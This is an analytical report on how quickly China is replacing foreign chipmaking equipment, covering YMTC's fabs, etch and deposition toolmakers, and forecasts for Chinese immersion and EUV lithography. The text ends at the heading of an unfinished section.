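CSET's data also exclude machines that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. Huawei has set up equipment subsidiaries to supply its own network of fabs, so the sales figures may understate China's progress.

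China's largest toolmaker, Naura, sells both etch and deposition equipment, and AMEC is best known for etchers. Each had about 5% of world dry etch sales in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that Naura has deployed etchers on SMIC's 14 nm line and is testing them on the 7 nm line. Naura also supplies etchers for NAND chips with more than 300 layers. Both SMIC lines meet the definition of advanced logic in the October 2022 US export controls, and the NAND chips have more than twice the threshold number of layers.

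Among deposition tools, Naura has advanced most in physical vapour deposition. Its world share rose from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024, more than twice the combined share of all suppliers outside the United States and China. A Chinese fab that has lost access to an American machine of this type is now more likely to find a replacement from Naura than from a Japanese supplier. This matters because most of the machines on the strictest American list deposit metal. However, Naura's market share does not prove that its machines can fill the narrow holes the list describes.

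Chinese companies have made less progress in the other deposition technologies. They had 7% of world sales in chemical vapour deposition in 2024, and Piotech, a specialist, had gained nearly all of its share in the previous two years. In atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips need most, they had less than 1% and had gained no share since 2019.

### YMTC before and after the controls

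YMTC is the best-documented case of a Chinese chipmaker trying to do without American equipment. It began the effort in 2019, soon after Washington ruined Fujian Jinhua, another memory maker. KrASIA's *US-China tech war*, republished from *Nikkei Asia*, describes how YMTC and its suppliers spent two years tracing the origin of everything in its production lines, down to the screws and bearings inside the machines. They recorded each part's delivery time and whether an alternative existed, and scored every supplier for geopolitical risk.

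Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that YMTC denied having set up a task force to replace American suppliers. But *China Chipmakers Speed Up Effort to Cut Reliance on US Supplies* (Cheng and Li, 2020) had already cited people familiar with plans at YMTC and SMIC to test Chinese and other non-American machines on their production lines. YMTC had good reason to deny such plans in public while it still needed American suppliers.

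After three years of this work, YMTC still depended heavily on American machines. Even today, Chinese equipment makes up only about 20% of its first two fabs, according to *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격* (임, 2026). American companies supplied perhaps 60% of the rest, which was about their share of world sales of both etch and deposition equipment, the tools NAND production relies on. If so, about half of YMTC's equipment was American before the 2022 controls.

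The controls therefore hit YMTC hard. Che and Liu wrote in *‘De-Americanize’* that YMTC's plans for a new factory "fell into disarray" in October 2022. The company then laid off up to 10% of its nearly 6,000 staff, according to Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts ‘Hundreds’ Of Staff*.

Within two years, YMTC was again making some of the most advanced NAND in the world. Bloomberg's *YMTC Refines Chip Tech With Chinese Tools, TechInsights Says* (2024) reported TechInsights' finding that YMTC's latest products rivalled those of the market leaders. By then, YMTC was using machines from AMEC, Naura and Piotech as well as from ASML and Lam.

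The design of YMTC's chips probably made American etchers easier to replace. YMTC makes its 294-layer chips by joining two shorter stacks, according to Notebookcheck's *YMTC builds homegrown NAND production line to sidestep U.S. sanctions*. An etcher therefore drills through only about half the layers at a time, which is much easier than drilling through all of them at once. YMTC planned to join three stacks in later chips. Joining stacks can make up for a weaker etcher, but the extra steps reduce a fab's output and raise costs.

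By the second quarter of 2026, YMTC had 14% of world NAND shipments and had overtaken Japan's Kioxia to become the third-largest supplier, behind Samsung and SK hynix. *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) reported that YMTC was close to SK hynix in revenue share and made a more advanced mix of chips. YMTC has since greatly increased the share of Chinese equipment it plans to use in new fabs, as the table shows.

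| YMTC fabs | Status in late 2026 | Chinese share of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | About 200,000 wafers a month, almost at full capacity | about 20% |
| Third | Due to start by the end of the year and reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 | over 50% |
| Fourth | Construction due to begin in 2027; no formal orders for machines yet | 60–70% (planned) |

Reuters reported that the Chinese equipment in the third fab includes critical machines for stacking layers. The fourth fab is meant for chips with more than 300 layers. Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), which summarises a later Reuters report, reports that Chinese companies already supply much of YMTC's cleaning and polishing equipment, but that YMTC still depends on foreign companies for scanners and inspection machines.

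### How much of the recovery was Chinese

YMTC regained its position mainly with foreign machines. Its third fab had not yet started production by the second quarter of 2026, so the 14% share came entirely from the first two fabs, where about 80% of the equipment is foreign. Much of it is American, bought before the cut-off, and YMTC has managed to keep it running.

Chinese machines probably made up a larger share of the equipment added when those two fabs expanded. YMTC was on course for a capacity of about 130,000 wafers a month in late 2024 and now has about 200,000. If equipment grew in line with capacity, the extra 70,000 wafers a month required 35% of the equipment now in the fabs. Even if every Chinese machine in the two fabs had gone into that expansion, Chinese companies would have supplied only 57% of the equipment for it (20 / 35). The real share must be lower, because YMTC was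 already using Chinese machines before the expansion.

A similar calculation gives an idea of who is replacing the American machines in the third fab. Suppose that the equipment in the first two fabs is 20% Chinese, 50% American and 30% Japanese, Dutch or other, and that the third fab's is 50% Chinese, with no American machines. Chinese companies would then have replaced three-fifths of the American share, and other foreign companies two-fifths. If the Chinese share reaches 70% in the fourth fab, Chinese companies could replace the whole American share there, while other foreign suppliers keep their 30%.

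These shares may also overstate Chinese companies' progress. Reports of the 50% and 70% figures don't make clear whether they are shares of spending or of the number of machines. If they are shares of machines, and foreign machines cost 1.8 times as much on average, 50% of the machines is only 36% of the spending, and 70% is 56%.

Even so, YMTC's experience contradicts the estimate that replacing etch and deposition machines for NAND would take decades. YMTC equipped a fab with more than half Chinese equipment about four years after the ban, or seven years after starting its own programme. The case is weaker evidence on whether Chinese companies could have done this without Japan and the Netherlands, because Tokyo Electron and ASML could still sell YMTC many of the machines that China did not make well. YMTC also planned a pilot line with only Chinese machines for the second half of 2025,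 and its yields would be far better evidence of what China can do "by itself" than any market share.

### The weakest categories

Inspection and measurement remain China's largest weakness outside lithography. Yole Group puts the localisation rate at about 12%, but that includes simpler machines for older chips, so the rate for advanced fabs is probably lower. KLA has improved its defect-finding software over many years with data from the world's leading fabs, and Chinese rivals cannot obtain this data. Dutch and Japanese alternatives are scarce. A decade or more is still a reasonable estimate for replacing American tools in this category.

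Chinese companies are equally weak in ion implanters, but their largest gain of 2025 was in these tools. Chinese suppliers have hardly started in atomic layer deposition, but a fab can buy the equipment from ASM International or Kokusai for as long as the Dutch and Japanese governments allow it. If those governments stopped most sales, a shortage of atomic layer deposition tools could delay an advanced fab more than a shortage of etching tools would.

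Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign components. Localisation rates don't reflect this, because a machine counts as Chinese wherever its parts come from. Since losing access to American parts in October 2022, Chinese toolmakers have had to use Chinese parts or buy from countries with looser rules. If imported parts made up 40% of the value of a typical Chinese machine, China's 23% share of equipment spending would fall to about 14% by value added.

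YMTC is trying to close this gap by developing suppliers around its fabs in Wuhan. In 2026, 17 companies signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan to supply equipment, materials and components there, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs with 'Wutong Tree'* (2026). The US Congress has noticed the same dependence. In November 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes in the controls on chipmaking machines and their components, where Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued for tighter rules in *Protecting the Foundation*.

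### Forecasts and results

Chinese executives have tended to predict the direction of progress correctly but greatly overestimate its speed. In 2023 Gerald Yin, AMEC's founder, said that Chinese products could replace about 80% of restricted imports by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Chipmaker Says it Is Replacing Sanctioned Tools Rapidly*. The article presents this as a forecast about machines. If Yin meant machines, he was badly wrong, since YMTC still needed Lam a year later. But he also expected AMEC to be back at full capacity by the second half of 2024, so he may have meant the parts that AMEC itself imported, which would be a more modest claim that outsiders cannot easily check.

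AMEC's forecasts about etchers are easier to test. It expected its share of the Chinese market for one main type of plasma etcher to rise from about 25% to 60% within a few quarters, and its share for the other type to reach 75% almost as soon. Together, these would have given AMEC more than 60% of Chinese etcher sales. In 2025, all Chinese companies, including AMEC and Naura, received 37% of Chinese spending on etchers, according to the research firm MIR. That was up from 10% in 2021, so AMEC was right to expect rapid growth. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2026 Yin was still publicly urging Chinese fabs to try Chinese machines on their production lines, this time on state television with SMIC's founder.

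The Chinese government has also missed targets. Its 2015 roadmap for the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan called for Chinese companies to supply half the equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips before 2020. They had about 1% of the world market for fab equipment in 2019, so they must have missed that target by a wide margin. The target for 20 to 14 nm chips was 30% before 2025. In September 2024, analysts at the equity research firm Bernstein thought China might miss its equipment goals, according to CSIS. China did beat a less demanding target of 30% for all equipment in use in 2025, if JW Insights' figure of 35% is right.

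Some sceptics' forecasts were also wrong. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, predicted that China's plans would fall short because of international competition and a lack of skilled people. This prediction held for the next two years but not since. Yole Group later wrote "How wrong we were" about Western commentators' assumption of a 10 to 20 year lead.

Extending the past trend does not show how quickly China could replace foreign equipment. Yole's localisation rate rose by 3.8 percentage points a year between 2021 and 2025, and at that pace it would take another 20 years to reach 100%. Yole expects slightly slower growth, to 39% in 2030. These figures seem to support "decades", but the rate includes scanners and all the foreign machines that fabs can still buy and have little reason to replace. In MIR's figures for single categories, etching gained 27 points in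 four years and would reach 100% in about nine more at the same pace. Cleaning gained only 7 points, from 23% to 30%, and would need 40 years, although cleaning machines are among the easier ones to make. Japanese companies lead in cleaning and have kept selling to China, so most fabs had no need to switch.

Allen later forecast that China would need years rather than decades to replace American equipment. For the deposition and etch machines used to make memory chips, that forecast has so far held up better than the estimate in his earlier paper.

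### Whether the controls speeded China up

American critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to build the machines it could no longer buy. CSET partly agrees, judging that restrictions on foreign machines had "almost certainly" increased demand for Chinese ones and so helped Chinese toolmakers grow. China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, also said the toolmakers' rise was widely seen as a direct response to the controls.

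CSIS gives more weight to Chinese policy. The government made self-sufficiency in chip technology a goal in its 2006 science plan. In 2014 it published a guideline that proposed the Big Fund and listed equipment among the industries to develop, according to the Hoover Institution. The roadmap with equipment targets followed in 2015. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main American controls. China also came to dominate solar cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted.

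CSIS tested whether the October 2022 export controls had caused the boom in research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew extremely fast from 2015 onwards. If the controls had caused the boom, growth should have speeded up after they took effect. But growth slowed somewhat after 2021, though spending kept rising strongly.

CSIS offers two possible reasons for the slowdown. The early American measures, from 2018 to 2020, may have frightened the Chinese government and chipmakers into supporting local toolmakers without cutting them off from foreign help. By 2022, the government and chipmakers were already investing almost as much as the industry could use, and the new controls mainly took away American parts and advice. Alternatively, chipmakers may have spent so much on stockpiling foreign machines that they temporarily wanted fewer Chinese ones.

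The spending data leave out Huawei's subsidiaries and the scanner maker SMEE, and they include some of Naura's work on batteries and solar cells. They also measure the development of machines rather than their sale, and the controls were more likely to affect sales first. A chipmaker may refuse for years to risk its yields on an unproven Chinese machine, then accept it within months of losing its American supplier. Piotech's rapid growth after 2022 fits this explanation. So does the Chinese share's rise of 27 percentage points in etching, where American companies led, compared with 7 in cleaning, where Japanese companies led.

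American companies also dominate ion implanters, yet China still buys only about 12% of its implanters from domestic makers. Losing a supplier helps a Chinese rival only if the rival already has a machine that works. Most plausibly, two decades of Chinese policy produced working machines, and American controls, or the fear of them, persuaded more fabs to buy those machines. The effects of policy and controls are hard to separate. In its 2019 programme, for example, the state-backed company YMTC was acting on fear of controls that did not yet apply to it.

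Other pressures make the most recent figures even harder to interpret. The Chinese government unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half their equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2026 the AI boom also made both new and second-hand foreign machines scarce, and 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] “신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회*, expected the shortage to bring Chinese machines into production lines sooner. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that Chinese toolmakers are undercutting one another to win orders and that their profit margins have mostly not kept up with their sales. A Naura etcher raises the localisation rate by the same amount whether a fab bought it because it was cheap, because Lam had a long waiting list, or because Washington had cut the fab off from American equipment.

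## How long China would need to build its own lithography machines

China will probably not make 7 nm chips in large volumes on its own immersion scanners before the early or mid-2030s. Making 5 nm chips on its own EUV machines will more likely take until the late 2030s. ASML already makes both kinds of machine, so China could have them much sooner if the Dutch government let it buy them.

### What Dutch help would mean

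American companies have no lithography sales in China for Dutch and Japanese suppliers to take over. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict scanner exports to China themselves, so they would have to lift those controls for their companies to help. The AI Futures Project cites 2024 figures showing that ASML had 98.7% of the market for immersion scanners and Japan's Nikon had the other 1.3%, so in practice the decision is mostly up to the Dutch government.

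If the Dutch government lifted its export controls, Chinese fabs could buy scanners from ASML without anyone having to develop a new machine. A fab would have to wait for ASML to fill earlier orders, then install and qualify the scanner. Installing and qualifying the more advanced immersion models should take months, because SMIC already runs older machines of the same family.

EUV would take longer, because no Chinese fab has used it. ASML began shipping its first EUV scanner for high-volume production in 2017, and Samsung and TSMC put it to commercial use in 2019. Two years is therefore a reasonable minimum for SMIC, which has less experience than either company and can't buy many of the other machines a 5 nm fab needs. That is close to the "year or two" that Allen and Benson gave for replacing American equipment.

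### What SMIC makes on imported scanners

China can make advanced chips without its own lithography machines as long as the imported ones keep working. SMIC makes 7 nm chips for Huawei and others on foreign machines acquired before the controls, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* A second Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, may soon make 7 nm chips too, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026).

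SMIC does this by multipatterning. In theory, two exposures can print lines about 36 nm apart, which is close enough for a 7 nm process. The closest lines in a 5 nm process are roughly 30 nm apart, so printing them takes three or four exposures, or more deposition and etching.

SMIC has gone beyond 7 nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, it uses ASML's scanners to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with a process called N+3, which the industry usually places in the 5 nm class. The AI Futures Project still treated 7 nm as SMIC's most advanced node in June 2026, because too few of its 5 nm chips seemed to work. Both accounts can be right, since Huawei cannot order such chips from TSMC and may be willing to pay for a process with poor yields.

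SMIC can also increase its output of advanced chips before China has a suitable scanner of its own, by improving yields or by switching scanners from older chips to newer ones. A fab that raises its yield from 30% to 60% gets twice as many working chips from the same machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. Its fabs for older chips can still buy ASML's NXT:1980i, which can make 7 nm chips.

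By a rough calculation, moving ten scanners from 28 nm to 7 nm production would add almost 22,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, if the fab had enough of the other machines. This assumes that each scanner exposes an average of 150 wafers an hour over a 30-day month, stoppages included, and that a 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion exposures. Each scanner then supports about 2,160 wafers a month (150 × 720 / 50).

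Chinese scanners could increase the output of 7 nm chips well before they can make those chips, by taking over 28 nm work from ASML's machines. Twenty Chinese scanners, each half as fast as ASML's, would free ten ASML machines for 7 nm work.

### SMEE and Yuliangsheng

China's oldest scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), has been trying to build DUV machines since it was founded in 2002. It was set up to build a dry argon fluoride scanner for a state research programme but fell well short, and the government had to start a second programme in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a krypton fluoride scanner, then dropped it for lack of interest.

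SMEE built a prototype dry argon fluoride scanner for 90 nm chips in 2011. Tom's Hardware reports that the company was mass-producing this type by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project found negligible sales. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia about seeing an SMEE scanner in a customer's fab. The customer said it still didn't work properly after a year there. SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion scanner in 2023, but no fab has deployed it. The company has done better with older i-line machines, where it is displacing foreign suppliers, according to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment*.

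SMEE struggles to improve its scanners partly because fabs that can buy from ASML have little reason to use them. A toolmaker improves a scanner by studying the wafers that customers run through it, but ASML's machines give fabs better yields and more wafers an hour. TrendForce considers the lack of close feedback from fabs the critical barrier for Chinese toolmakers at advanced nodes.

Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, has had more help from customers. It belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. *Nikkei Asia* reported that Yuliangsheng was also getting staff and technical help from SMEE. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion scanner. The newspaper compared the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from the late 2000s.

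### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype EUV machine, which generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters revealed it in December 2025. Former ASML engineers finished the machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus. The Reuters report, which Daily Sabah republished as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the secret project.

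EUV light is difficult to produce and easily absorbed. ASML's machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits the light. Because air and glass absorb EUV, it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors rather than pass through lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% at each reflection, leaving less than 3% after ten (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

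The mirrors are the project's weakest point, because China cannot get optics like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The light source is another weak point. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. With the same mirrors and photoresist, each exposure would take about six times as long at 100 watts.

The prototype also relies heavily on foreign parts. According to Reuters' sources, the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Getting parts this way can support an experiment, but not the production of dozens of machines a year.

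China's government wants working chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Even then, commercial production could be many years away. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019. If China also took 18 years from its 2025 prototype, it would reach that stage in 2043.

### The June 2026 forecast

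In June 2026 The Substrate published a joint forecast with the AI Futures Project of when two kinds of Chinese lithography machine would be in large-scale commercial use: immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips, and EUV scanners for chips at 5 nm or better. A prototype or a handful of working chips would not count.

The forecasters used ASML's history in two ways. Their industry-level method starts with the year China began and adds the time the world's chip industry needed to bring a technology from its beginnings to commercial use. Their product-level method finds the old ASML machine most similar to China's latest one and adds the time ASML and its customers needed from there.

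| Milestone and method | Time needed elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV, industry | 30 years, from the first DUV machine for research (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV, industry | 27 years, from ASML's first krypton fluoride scanner (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first krypton fluoride scanner | 2038 |
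| 7 nm immersion DUV, product | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV, product | 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | 23 years, from the first commercial consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2015, "Made in China 2025" | 2038 |
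| 5 nm EUV, industry | 23 years, as above | 2021, Huawei and others step up work | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to 2020 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV, product | 14 years, from ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2020 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

The forecasters took the midpoint of each pair as the median. Both methods give a median of about 2035 for immersion scanners. For EUV, the medians are 2041 and 2038. Measured from October 2022, the full ranges are 10 to 16 years for immersion scanners and 15 to 22 years for EUV. "Decades" would exaggerate the time needed for immersion scanners but would be about right for the slowest EUV case.

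These dates depend heavily on which events the forecasters treated as equivalent. SMEE's first programme failed, so 2008 may be a fairer starting year than 2002, and adding 30 years would then give 2038 instead of 2032. The product-level dates for EUV may be too early, because ASML was shipping its demonstration machines to customers in 2006, while the Chinese prototype had not left its laboratory.

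Other choices probably make the immersion dates too late. ASML's customers didn't yet need a 7 nm scanner in 2007. TSMC couldn't begin 7 nm production until its whole process was ready in 2018, but SMIC already has a 7 nm process and would only have to fit a new scanner into it. The eight-year estimate, which ends when ASML shipped a suitable machine, is therefore a better guide than the 11-year one.

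The forecast also draws on only one company's history. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site pointed out that the upper limit could be "never", since China's success isn't guaranteed. Another thought China would be much faster because it could avoid ASML's dead ends. Both objections are fair. The forecasters presented their dates as a starting point to adjust, but gave no adjusted dates.

### Why China could be faster or slower than ASML

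To reach the 7 nm milestone by 2030, China would have to work 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast as ASML and its customers, doing in five years what took them eight or 11. For EUV, it would have to work 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast. The forecasters gave several reasons why China might speed up.

China already knows which technical approach works. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin, so a Chinese team can start with tin. Decades of published research describe the rest of the approach. But a team can know that a mirror has to be almost perfectly smooth without knowing how to polish it that well.

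Espionage could provide some of the missing detail. The AI Futures Project says China has hacked ASML several times and a former employee took secrets to China, though ASML judged that the theft was probably not material to its business. In its 2023 annual report, ASML said attacks were becoming more frequent. The AI Futures Project expects that a determined state effort would probably get past the company's defences.

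Experienced engineers are probably more useful to China than stolen files, because they also know things nobody wrote down. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering EUV would have been nearly impossible without ASML's veterans. China's recruitment drive offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some recruits worked under false names. Earlier, Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, brought engineers with him to the chipmaker SMIC and helped turn it into a serious competitor.

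China can also learn from the ASML machines it owns. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines. Engineers can use foreign parts to work on a complete machine while Chinese suppliers are still developing their own parts.

AI could speed up China's work, an advantage ASML did not have in the 2010s. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and the forecasters think coding agents could already help write it. Later, better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. The forecasters say the size of this speedup is a large source of uncertainty. AI should help most with software and least with work such as mirror-making, where Zeiss needs months for a single mirror.

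Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The third phase of the Big Fund has about $48 billion and an explicit mandate to support lithography. Chinese suppliers know that the state wants EUV machines, whereas ASML's suppliers had to guess whether EUV would ever be profitable. Chinese fabs might also want more than 100 EUV machines a year to make AI chips, compared with the tens that ASML's first customers bought.

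Most of the reasons to expect a later date concern companies other than the toolmaker. Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf were world leaders before they worked on EUV, whereas many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. One slow supplier can delay the whole machine. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for older krypton fluoride and argon fluoride scanners, and they have barely begun research on EUV photoresist. A Chinese EUV scanner might therefore still need Japanese photoresist.

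ASML also had the world's best chipmakers as partners, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it to keep EUV development going. Chinese fabs have less experience, so they may find it harder to tell whether a scanner or some other machine ruined a wafer. They also lack some of the advanced etch, deposition and measuring machines needed to test a scanner at 5 nm.

For immersion scanners, the advantages seem to outweigh these problems. The technology is over 20 years old, China has many examples to study, and SMIC already has the process, so a date near the early end of the forecast is plausible. For EUV, China has fewer examples and weaker suppliers, so there is less reason to expect it to beat ASML's pace by much.

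### Aishengna's first machines

A month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital, and it has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

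Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the company has disclosed nothing. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. According to The Information, the first customers would be SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.

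Five machines hardly amount to "mass production". According to Tom's Hardware, ASML deploys about 130 immersion scanners a year. 박 (2026) reported in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* that Bank of America calculated ASML would lose only 2.4% of its revenue even if Aishengna met its target for 2027.

Aishengna also relies on foreign suppliers. Many of the critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays in getting them. Japan could therefore slow the project by restricting exports of these parts, unless Chinese suppliers can provide substitutes.

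The AI Futures Project and The Substrate do not appear to have replied publicly to these reports, but their method can be used to estimate the effect. They had expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine like ASML's 2009 NXT:1950i ready for commercial production in 2027. If Aishengna reached that level in 2026, China is one year ahead of their assumption. Adding the six years ASML took to get from the NXT:1950i to the NXT:1980Di gives 2032 instead of 2033, and adding the nine years from 2009 until TSMC's 7 nm production gives 2035 instead of 2036.

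Even this small change assumes that the new machines work well in a fab. The forecasters had advised readers to pay little attention to announcements of single machines and to watch whether chipmakers used them to process real wafers. They said that SMIC using many Yuliangsheng machines in production would matter far more than an announcement from SMEE.

### From first delivery to 7 nm production

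Korean experts expect yield and throughput tests of the first machines at 28 nm to take two to three years, according to *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026). They estimate that only 10 to 20% of chips will work at first, while profitable mass production needs 90%. At a 15% yield, a fab has to process six times as many wafers as at 90% to get the same number of working chips. If the experts are right about the testing time, regular 28 nm production on Chinese scanners would begin in about 2028 or 2029.

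At 7 nm, a scanner has to align its exposures much more accurately. For example, a chip might have metal lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, with each of two exposures printing every other line. If the second exposure is 2.5 nm off, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm, which may be tolerable. If it is 10 nm off, half the gaps shrink to 10 nm and many lines are likely to touch.

ASML's best immersion scanners keep overlay error to about 2.5 nm while processing 330 wafers an hour. Aishengna has published neither figure for its machine. Tom's Hardware reports that the machine can reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but that doesn't mean a fab could make such chips in volume. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a much simpler krypton fluoride scanner with an overlay error of 15 nm, which suggests that its proven products are still far behind ASML's.

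Speed also matters, because each 7 nm wafer goes through the scanners many times. If the Chinese machines were accurate but slow, SMIC could compensate by installing more of them, as long as Aishengna could build enough. If production doubled every year after 2027, Aishengna would make 40 machines in 2028, 80 in 2029 and 160 in 2030, more than ASML makes now. This would require a supply of lenses and lasers that China does not yet have.

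Chinese industry leaders have been fairly cautious about these dates. According to the AI Futures Project, an article by Chinese academics and executives from companies including Naura and YMTC proposed goals for the five-year plan ending in 2030. The goals included stable production at 14 nm and trial operation of an all-Chinese 7 nm line. If China met those goals, large-scale 7 nm production would follow in the early 2030s.

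Official targets have been less realistic. The "Made in China 2025" roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS. Aishengna's first machines came at least a year late, and fabs are still testing them.

### Why other forecasts give different dates

Several other forecasts look much more optimistic, mostly because they concern easier milestones. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the dates UBS gave for both kinds of scanner in September 2026. Dylan Patel, head of SemiAnalysis, gave his own dates in March. Metaculus, a website where the public can make forecasts, had several questions on Chinese lithography in September 2025. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked a similar crowd in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi)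 photolithography machines* (2024).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use of Chinese immersion scanners for 7 nm | 2032–2038 |
| UBS | High-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners | 2028–2031 |
| Patel | DUV machines made entirely in China | by 2030 |
| Metaculus | Volume production somewhere on a Chinese immersion scanner | 80% before 2028 |
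| RAND's crowd | Chinese immersion scanner that processes 140 wafers an hour | 37% before 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use of Chinese EUV scanners for 5 nm | 2037–2044 |
| UBS | Chinese EUV scanner | unlikely before 2036 |
| Patel | "Pre-commercial" Chinese EUV scanner | by 2030 |
| Metaculus | Chinese fab using EUV in volume production | 90% before 2033 |

UBS and the AI Futures Project disagree less than the table suggests, because a company can build many immersion scanners for 28 nm chips years before it has one good enough for 7 nm. UBS's analysts studied Chinese patents on light sources and lasers and judged them comparable to ASML's from around 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, the NXT:1950i in 2009 and the NXT:1980Di in 2015. If China is at ASML's 2004 level in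 2026 and progresses at the same pace, it would ship equivalents of the two later machines in 2031 and 2037.

However, laser patents are weak evidence about lenses or overlay. The machine SMIC is testing seems technically closer to ASML's machines from 2007 or 2009. UBS's date for immersion scanners is plausible for scanners that can make 28 nm chips, but probably too early for ones that can make 7 nm chips.

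Patel's EUV forecast could be correct and still mean little for commercial production. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML's own machines were arguably "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019. That term would apply both to a Chinese machine that printed its first test chips in 2030 and to one that was almost ready for sale.

ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. That estimate describes how far behind China was, and China could catch up faster or slower than ASML covered the same ground. The gap also depends on the machine. Shilov, in *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, thought that China was unlikely to build anything like ASML's NXT:2000i scanner soon, but that a less advanced one could be much easier to copy.

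Other opinions vary just as widely. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Star in *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a single demonstration of Chinese EUV was possible but high-volume manufacturing within a decade was unlikely. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese progress in lithography could take five, 10 or 15 years. He doubted that the machines would compete with ASML's but thought they would be "good enough for China".

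The wording of the Metaculus questions explains some of their high probabilities. The question about a Chinese fab using EUV in volume production would count an imported machine, which China could get if, for instance, the Dutch government changed its policy. On another question, about when China would manufacture EUV equipment domestically, 28 forecasters gave a median date of June 2027, but the AI Futures Project thinks a single prototype might count. The 80% forecast for immersion scanners in volume production before 2028 looks too high, because two to three years of testing remain.

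RAND's question was stricter. The scanner had to be at least about half as fast as ASML's NXT:2100i, and machines for research or demonstration didn't count. The crowd gave a 63% chance that China would fail to produce such a scanner before 2026, and China did fail. RAND also asked experts in a workshop, who did slightly better than the crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026). They put more weight on how little time China had. But the deadline was only 13 months away when the crowd's forecast closed, so their success is weak evidence that anyone can predict the 2030s.

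## How long the export controls can hold

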